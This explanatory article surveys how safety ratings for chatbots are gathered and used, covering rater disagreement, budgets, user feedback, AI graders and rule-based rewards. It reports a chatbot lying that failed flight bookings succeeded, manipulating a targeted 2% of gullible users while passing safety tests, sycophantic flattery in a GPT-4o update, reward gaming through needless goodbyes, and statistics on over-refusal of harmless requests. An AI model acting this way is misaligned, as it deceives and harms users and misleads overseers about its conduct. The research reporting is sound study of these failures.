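
### Which groups differed?

A single conversation can't show whether two groups differ in general. Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 rater-conversation pairs. In their statistical model, each rating depends on an overall level, the rater's strictness, the conversation's riskiness and the rater's demographic groups. Without separating these effects, the hundreds of ratings from one very strict rater could look like independent signs of a group difference.

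Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of the two did. In the model, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters to call one safe. An average for all Asian raters, or for all women, would have hidden these differences. However, including these combinations improved the model's predictions only slightly, and a version without them explained most of the same variation.

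In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) asked instead whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means the group has a shared view of its own. To check whether a value could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details and recalculated it.

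| Group in DICES | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool. The low ratio for Asian women means they agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so one Asian woman's ratings could not represent those of the others.

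This part of the study included only nine White men and nine Asian women. After Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for the many groups they tested, only the table's ratio for White men remained statistically significant. The study is better evidence that safety judgements can vary systematically than that any particular group will always be stricter. In a second data set, on offensive social media posts, age and region mattered more, so developers cannot assume that the same demographic differences matter for every kind of harm.

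None of these measures shows which disagreements should affect training. Some raters may disagree because they know more about a harm that has affected them, while others may have misunderstood the question. Prabhakaran and colleagues say more work is needed to separate valuable disagreement from undesirable disagreement, such as disagreement caused by poor rater training.

### What a majority vote discards

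As with LaMDA's labels, a majority vote hides how divided the raters were. It can also erase a minority's view almost completely. Suppose a tenth of the rater pool belongs to a group whose members all consider a reply unsafe, while everyone else considers it safe. A random panel of three will include at least two members of the group only 2.8% of the time, so the other 97.2% of panels would mark the reply safe.

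The simplest remedy is to keep the individual ratings. In the lynching example, 64% of the raters who gave a definite answer chose "unsafe". A developer can train the classifier to predict that share, p, with the loss

−0.64 log p − 0.36 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.64. Training on the ratings one by one has the same effect. A developer who already pays for three ratings can therefore keep a two-to-one split as 67% at no extra cost. Even one rating per reply can teach a classifier about disagreement if the data contain many similar replies, because it will see "unsafe" on some and "safe" on others.

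Predicting one share for everyone still doesn't show who objects. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe several methods that keep more of this information. Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) added a second training task, so the model predicts the spread of ratings as well as the label. Davani and colleagues (2022) used one shared network to predict each rater's answer separately and combined the predictions only at the end. According to Aroyo and colleagues, this approach improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) added a layer for each demographic group.

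These methods leave the developer to decide when a filter should block a reply. It could block a reply if 30% of all users would object, or if half of any one group would. A stricter rule protects more people from replies they consider unsafe but causes more over-refusal. The developer can use the ratings to see the effects of each rule, but not to determine which rule is right.

The number of different raters matters too. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves that with a fixed group of raters, some error remains in a reward model however many examples each person labels. The same principle appears in a simple average. If m people each give n ratings, the variance of the average is

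(B + W/n) / m,

where B is the variance between people and W is the variance within one person's ratings. For a fixed total of nm ratings, only the first part, B/m, depends on how many people share the work. If the share of replies that people call unsafe varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 100 raters leave an error of about 1 point even with unlimited ratings, and 1,000 raters leave about 0.3.

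Spreading 144,000 ratings over more people therefore represents the wider population better, whether each reply gets one rating or three. But each person needs to rate enough replies for the developer to detect careless work. Khetan and colleagues' method relies on having enough ratings from each person, since it has no other way to assess a rater when nobody else has labelled the same examples.

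### Tests need a different balance

When a classifier learns from thousands of similar replies, mistakes in individual labels can average out. In a test, wrong labels make good and bad classifiers look more alike. If raters are right 80% of the time, a perfect classifier would agree with them on only 80% of replies. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would agree with them on 74%, if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The test would therefore show a gap of 6 points instead of the real 10. If each label were the majority vote of three such raters, the gap would be nearly 8.

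Recent research therefore often recommends more raters per test item than the usual three to five. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used five data sets to study how to divide a rating budget when comparing models. They found that adding raters per item improved the reliability of comparisons more than adding items did, and that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough if each item had more than ten.

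A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, took account of the fact that the same people rate many items. The researchers repeatedly drew items and raters at random from real data, then simulated two automatic graders. One answered like another sample of the human raters, and the other was the same except that 30% of its answers had been replaced at random. These are the smallest budgets they tested that could reliably identify the better grader:

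| Data and measure | Total ratings | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, agreement with the most common answer | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| DICES, match to the spread of answers | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxic comments, agreement with the most common answer | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, match to the spread of answers | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

The best balance between raters per item and number of items depended on the data and the measure. The tests on DICES needed dozens of raters per conversation, while for toxic comments, one rater per item was enough to measure agreement with the most common answer. Matching the full spread of opinion requires several raters for each item.

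Ignoring which rater gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. For the first test in the table, the probability of such a result by chance rose from 1.9% to 4.5% when the simulation accounted for the raters' identities. For the toxic comments, accounting for raters who had worked on the same batches raised the budget for the agreement test from 500 ratings to 2,500.

With 100 raters for each of ten conversations, a developer may be able to detect a grader that makes random mistakes everywhere. The developer would almost certainly miss a grader that fails only on a rare harm, because the ten conversations are unlikely to include that harm. The advice to use more raters per item therefore applies to measuring overall quality, but finding rare failures still requires many conversations or deliberate attacks.

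Comparisons between chatbots can also need more judgements than developers expect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates the number needed as 2.63/δ², where δ is how far the win rate is from 50%. That many judgements give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If people prefer one chatbot 56% of the time, the test needs about 731 comparisons, and at 52% it needs about 6,600. A small test that finds no difference therefore does not show that the chatbots are equally good.

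### How much safety data is enough?

Developers also have to weigh the number of safety examples against the rest of the training data. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested this for Meta's chatbot in *Llama 2*. They trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding a different share of about 100,000 safety samples to each, from none to all. They scored each version's replies with Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models.

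More safety data raised safety scores on risky prompts and, in particular, reduced the number of replies with very low scores. That reduction matters more than a change in the average if most harm comes from a few terrible replies. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, perhaps because there was already so much helpfulness data.

False refusals also increased, which that average doesn't show. They rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they sounded dangerous. Meta's own reward models supplied the safety scores, so some of the improvement may reflect what those models score highly rather than what people would consider safe. The experiment varied only the amount of safety data, so it can't show whether covering more kinds of harm or using more raters per reply would have been a better use of the money.

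Far smaller amounts of safety data can change a model's behaviour. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned open models on general instructions mixed with examples of unsafe requests and safe answers. A few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the training set, made the models substantially safer without much loss of general ability. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. The examples showed the models what to write, which teaches a generator more directly than ratings do, so the result doesn't mean that a few hundred safety ratings would be enough to train a classifier. It does suggest that after the first few hundred examples, a developer should include harmless requests that look risky, rather than only more refusals.

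The quality of the examples matters as well. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had released from its 2022 study. Other researchers had used the full data set, which also covers helpfulness, to train more than 200 models. The auditors first read 400 conversations to define three categories, then classified 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful:

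- 11.8% were acceptable, because the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem helpfully.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The assistant repeated the question, failed to understand it or produced nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the other reply was worse.

This quantifies the weakness of comparisons described earlier. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies is especially risky, because it would teach the generator to imitate harmful answers more than 40% of the time. Chehbouni and colleagues followed a procedure from Rafailov and colleagues and fine-tuned their own test models this way before applying DPO. A cheap safety rating on each preferred reply would have shown which ones to leave out. Buying more comparisons of the same kind would have added about four harmful examples for every acceptable one.

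The audit also found that adversarial collection produced uneven coverage. The crowdworkers' prompts ranged from violent crime to a harmless question about alphabet soup, but they weren't labeled for severity, so training gave them all equal weight. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness data. A model could learn from this to treat mentions of certain religions as a sign of danger.

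Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on different versions of the data to see whether such patterns affect behaviour. They chose older models because these had little safety training that could confuse the results. Training on Anthropic's data could make the models refuse harmless requests at different rates depending on which demographic group the request mentioned. More raters per reply would not have prevented this, because the problem was which conversations the data contained. To correct it, a developer would need ordinary, harmless conversations that mention the same groups.

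## Can users or AI graders take over from paid raters?

AI graders can do much of the rating once people have written precise rules and checked the graders' answers against their own. Users are a poor replacement for paid raters because they reward replies that please them, including flattery and false reassurance. Their conversations are still useful because they show what people really ask a chatbot and how they try to provoke it.

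### Shoppers' star ratings

Users give ratings for free and in large numbers, but a developer often can't tell what they were rating. On eBay's Spanish site, shoppers could rate the machine translation of a product's title from one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 product titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

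The researchers asked three bilingual annotators to rate 1,000 of the titles, and the annotators' average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one listing for bean seeds an average of 1.0, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been reacting to the product, its photograph or the sale. But the annotators also agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so careless shoppers can't explain the whole mismatch.

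Using the stars directly as rewards did not improve the translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 28.4 before training and 28.2 afterwards. Random rewards also gave 28.2. Training the system to imitate translations raised the score, but selecting them by their stars made little difference. The score was 34.4 with only the five-star translations, 34.2 with a random selection of the same size, and 34.5 with all the translations. The gain came from seeing product titles, which the system's earlier training data lacked. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on replies that users liked could easily make the mistake of crediting the users' ratings for an improvement, and would need a random selection of replies as a control.

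Shoppers' clicks were more useful than their star ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. For example, a shopper who typed "candado" for a bicycle lock should see "candado" in the title rather than another Spanish word for lock. This training raised the match between titles and searches from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% for imitation alone. A search shows what the shopper wanted, so the researchers could check the title against it. But a click on a chatbot's advice about medication would not show whether the advice was safe.

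### A public chatbot with hostile users

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States and let them mark each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor, BlenderBot 3x, trained on the results. About 30% of the users held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. That figure depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold, because the researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. It also depends on who uses the chatbot, since a small trial before the launch attracted far fewer hostile users than the public site did after news coverage.

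Hostile users are useful for finding failures. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6% in ordinary ones. The users' labels were less reliable. Of the replies that users flagged as inappropriate, crowdworkers considered 46% good. They considered 90% of the liked replies good, only somewhat more than the 83% for replies that users had not marked.

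Xu and colleagues compared the two sources of labels by training reward models on about 94,000 user reactions and 23,000 crowdworker labels, with others set aside for testing. They also tried removing users whose reactions often differed from a model's predictions, since such users might be careless or trying to mislead it.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on good and bad replies | Accuracy on a safety test |
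|---|---|---|
| User reactions | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| User reactions, without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and the cleaned user reactions | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, user reactions and older safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

The crowdworkers' labels did better although there were only a quarter as many. The comparison favours them somewhat, since crowdworkers also labelled the test replies. Adding the users' reactions improved general accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on safety. The best safety result required data that people had collected specifically for safety.

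Training a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using the CRINGE loss described earlier, gave no significant gain. Word overlap with experts' reference replies fell from 16.5 to 15.2. When a reward model trained on those ratings first labelled all the chatbot's replies, including those users hadn't rated, overlap rose to 16.8. Adding the crowdworker and safety data to the reward model's training raised it to 17.5. Users had rated fewer than one reply in twenty. A reward model could extend those few labels to the other replies and smooth out some of the noise.

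However, improving the chatbot's replies did not make them safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after training with the full reward model. Punishing unsafe replies separately helped little and made many answers incoherent, because the chatbot learned what to avoid but not what to write. Training it to give one stock reply in dangerous conversations raised the safe share to 99.4%, but it then used that reply everywhere. For the best version, the researchers trained the chatbot to give varied safe replies that named the subject, and penalised it for using them in harmless conversations. This version was safe 99.6% of the time and kept nearly all its gains in quality. An automatic classifier trained on data from the same deployment made these safety judgements.

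The 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x went through three rounds of training on replies labelled by the reward model and a safety classifier. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor, and 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%. The test used conversations that had been safe up to that point, so it doesn't show how the chatbot would respond to a determined attacker. The result is better evidence for training on users' conversations than for training on their ratings, since paid workers supplied many of the labels used to train the reward model.

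### What earned a heart

Meta later experimented on a much larger public chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts over thumbs because they were most strongly linked to whether new users were still active in their second week. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one.

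They combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote four replies to a prompt, trained on the one that scored highest, and repeated the process under a KL penalty. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied across three chatbots. Each chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

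| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28. With the smaller weight, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, allowing for chance.

The chatbot got some of its extra hearts by saying "bye". Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. In one case, a user typed gibberish several times and it kept answering with cheerful farewells. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The training overoptimised a signal that accurately described users'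 behaviour. Goodbyes did tend to come with hearts, but adding more of them did not make the conversations better.

The reward for hearts also worked against safety. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Removing such examples with a small safety classifier helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions. The researchers describe the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. They considered the smaller weight a healthier balance.

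Predicted hearts were more useful for forecasting users' reactions than as a training goal. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. A developer could therefore use the score to predict that users would dislike a new version. But the score was a poor guide to whether answers were true, so a good score would not show that the new version was accurate.

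### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, after training that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. The chatbot flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

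OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, and that the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

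Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To illustrate, suppose the main reward is 0.5 points higher for an honest reply than for a flattering one, and three separate changes each add 0.2 points to the flattering reply. The honest reply still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.1 after all three, so training will favour it.

The thumbs may not have been the main cause. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives the weight of the new reward or reports an experiment that removed it alone. The episode is better evidence that user trials can miss sycophancy. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test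 for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. User trials like this one also count thumbs, so a chatbot that has learned to earn thumbs in training will tend to do well in them.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That might reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but a user could stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees.

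### Learning which users to manipulate

A chatbot that can tell its users apart can please them in different ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. They used KTO, the direct method that needs only a good or bad label on each reply, and repeated the training on the model's latest replies.

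In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked for support in returning to a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Before this training, the model almost always behaved well in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

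The researchers then assumed that most users seeking this kind of support would reward honest advice, and only 2% would reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sensible answers. It could recognise the 2% from a description of the user at the start of the conversation, which said, for example, that the person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as they differed between the two groups.

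Ordinary safety tests mostly missed the problem. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training. Adding safety data from Anthropic and the Safe RLHF team improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the model had become safer.

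The users were simulated, and the simulation may exaggerate how easily a chatbot can identify people who are easy to manipulate. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give feedback in this way. Their experiment also shows that removing the reward model doesn't remove the incentive to exploit ratings. KTO trained the chatbot directly on the users' labels, and the error was in those labels.

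Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are easier to exploit because their messages can reveal something about them.

### Grading against written principles

An AI grader can apply a written standard to as many replies as a developer can afford to generate. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant at Anthropic without human labels of harm. They started with an assistant that had been trained only to be helpful, using people's comparisons of replies, and wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution".

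In the first stage, the assistant corrects its own answers. For example, when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant first names an app that would do it. The system then tells it to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking is an invasion of privacy and may be illegal. When the system tells it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking and explains why. The system can repeat this with other principles drawn at random. Supervised fine-tuning then trains a pre-trained model on the final answers.

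The second stage resembles ordinary reward-model reinforcement learning, with a language model in place of the raters for harmlessness:

1. The fine-tuned assistant writes two replies to each harmful prompt.
2. A language model reads both replies and one principle, and chooses the reply that fits the principle better.
3. These choices, together with people's comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model.
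4. The assistant trains to raise the reward model's score.

Before relying on AI graders, the researchers tested them on 438 pairs of replies that the team had written and ranked. Larger models picked the higher-ranked reply more often, and they improved further when they reasoned in writing before answering. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

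Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than Anthropic's earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive, because when it refused, it explained its objection instead of changing the subject.

Part of this improvement may have come from changing the standard rather than the grader. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas those who labelled the earlier training data had rewarded evasiveness. If the earlier crowdworkers had received the same instruction, their labels might also have produced a less evasive assistant. The experiment shows that AI labels can work, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI grader from that of clearer instructions.

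The written principles also make the standard easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels do. But Anthropic's researchers chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and a principle such as choosing the less harmful reply leaves the model to determine what counts as harm. The researchers warn that automating supervision could hide how decisions are made.

### OpenAI's yes-or-no rules

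In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave the AI grader less to decide. They divided a safety policy into short statements that the grader could mark as true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" or "complies with at least part of the request". Rules then define which combinations are best for each kind of request. A request for help with a crime should get a brief apology and a refusal without a lecture, a request to classify a hateful sentence should get an answer, and someone who expresses a wish to die should get an empathetic reply.

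For each statement, the grader gives a probability φ that it is true. The total reward is

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where R₀ is the score from a reward model trained on people's helpfulness comparisons and the weights w determine how much each statement counts. There are also a few terms for broader classes, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised

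max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

over pairs of these replies. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point.

Suppose a user asks a harmless question about bleach, and an overcautious reward model scores a good answer at 1.0 and a refusal at 1.4. The loss for this pair is 1.4. The method then adds the grader's probabilities to each score, weighted by 1.5 for "complies" and −2 for "refuses". If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02 for the answer, and 0.05 and 0.98 for the refusal, the totals become 2.39 and −0.49. The answer now scores well above the refusal, so the loss is zero. These numbers are invented, but the method adjusts scores in this way.

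The researchers compared the result with a model trained on human safety data. Annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7, and these ratings became comparisons for a reward model. Researchers who did not know which model had written each reply then judged the finished models:

| Training data | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
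|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, a and b, as 2ab/(a + b). Rule-based rewards scored highest because they almost removed over-refusal, but the model trained on human ratings was safer. Based on the percentages, the model trained with rule-based rewards gave about 35 fewer needless refusals in this test than the model trained on human ratings, but nine or ten more unsafe replies. A developer who considers an unsafe reply more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the model trained on human ratings.

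A test on 790 unsafe requests from real conversations shows the same trade-off more clearly. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 98.8% of replies safe for the model trained on human ratings and 95.2% for the model trained with rule-based rewards. The rule grader's figures were 99.8% and 96.0%. On 198 harmless requests that sound dangerous, however, the model trained with rules answered 99.5% and the model trained on human ratings answered 95.5%. Mu and colleagues describe the two as comparable in safety, which understates the gap on real unsafe requests.

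Much of the over-refusal came from gaps in the human data. The first model trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Annotators had labelled many good refusals of dangerous requests, but only a third of the harmless prompts had an example of a bad refusal. The reward model therefore scored needless refusals almost as highly as real answers, even though human ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added refusals to the harmless prompts and retrained the model, and the table shows this corrected version.

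An AI grader avoids this failure because it judges the generator's new replies during training, so it can penalise the generator as soon as it refuses a harmless request. Human ratings and the AI grader also worked well together. When the researchers added rule-based rewards to the reward model trained on human ratings, over-refusal fell by 16% in a smaller version of the chatbot.

### Models that reason about the rules

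OpenAI has since trained models to write out their reasoning about safety policies before they answer (Guan et al., 2024, *Deliberative Alignment*). A model first sees the relevant policy and reasons about how it applies to a request. A grader that also has the policy selects the best examples, and developers fine-tune the model on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall it. The grader then supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. People write the policies, but they don't have to write or label the training answers.

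Safe-completion training, from Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, changes what the graders reward. Earlier training largely sorted requests into those to answer and those to refuse. That works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Safe-completion training judges the reply instead, with the reward

helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. With invented scores, detailed dangerous instructions might get 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and general advice that leaves out the dangerous details 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Unlike the weighted sum in rule-based rewards, multiplication prevents helpfulness from making up for a safety score of zero.

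Both methods still depend on the grader. If the grader misinterprets a policy, the model can learn to misapply the rule even while quoting it accurately.

### The work that people still do

In all these systems, people decide what counts as safe. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles for Constitutional AI, and OpenAI's wrote the policy behind rule-based rewards. People also supplied the helpfulness comparisons for both, because it is harder to write rules for a good explanation or letter than for a safe response.

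People also check the AI graders. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand and revised the grader's instructions until its answers matched theirs well enough. This took far fewer labels than a human-rated training set, but the labels had to come from people who knew the policy thoroughly. When the researchers cut the human safety data down to 518 replies, the chatbot trained on it did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal than the one trained with rules. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small number of careful labels is more useful for checking a grader than for training a reward model.

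Some developers also continued to train on human safety judgements. Meta's 2025 experiment with hearts used a safety reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons. OpenAI's practice is less clear. Its account of the GPT-4o update lists safety among the qualities it rewards in training, but doesn't say whether that reward comes from paid raters, AI graders or both. It does say that people wrote some of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, and that expert testers spend significant time with each new model before launch.

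### One grader's mistakes

Human raters make mistakes. When Mu and colleagues asked annotators to rank replies about self-harm, some favoured those that gave an American hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. If some of a hundred raters have this habit, the others may disagree with them, but a single AI grader with the same habit would apply it to every reply in the training data. The researchers warn that moving supervision from people to language models may magnify the models' biases.

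A weak grader can do more harm than good. On the 518 hand-labelled replies, the smallest grader judged 44% of the yes-or-no statements correctly, which is worse than guessing. The next two sizes reached 68% and 75%, and the largest reached 94%. Chatbots trained with small graders mostly learned to refuse. Even at 94% accuracy, errors are common, because the grader checks about 15 statements for a request that the chatbot should refuse. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all 15 right only about 37% of the time. Many of these mistakes would not change which reply ranks highest, but training will favour any kind of reply that the grader consistently overrates.

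Williams and colleagues saw this happen when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking example, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this as harmful. In other settings, the filtering removed most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline replies that remained.

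A random check of the grades can easily miss such errors when they all concern one rare subject. People are more likely to find them by looking for replies whose scores have risen most during training, and by writing test conversations about each rule and each kind of user. The grader can then score millions of replies, leaving people to check the few hundred where its mistakes are most likely to matter.
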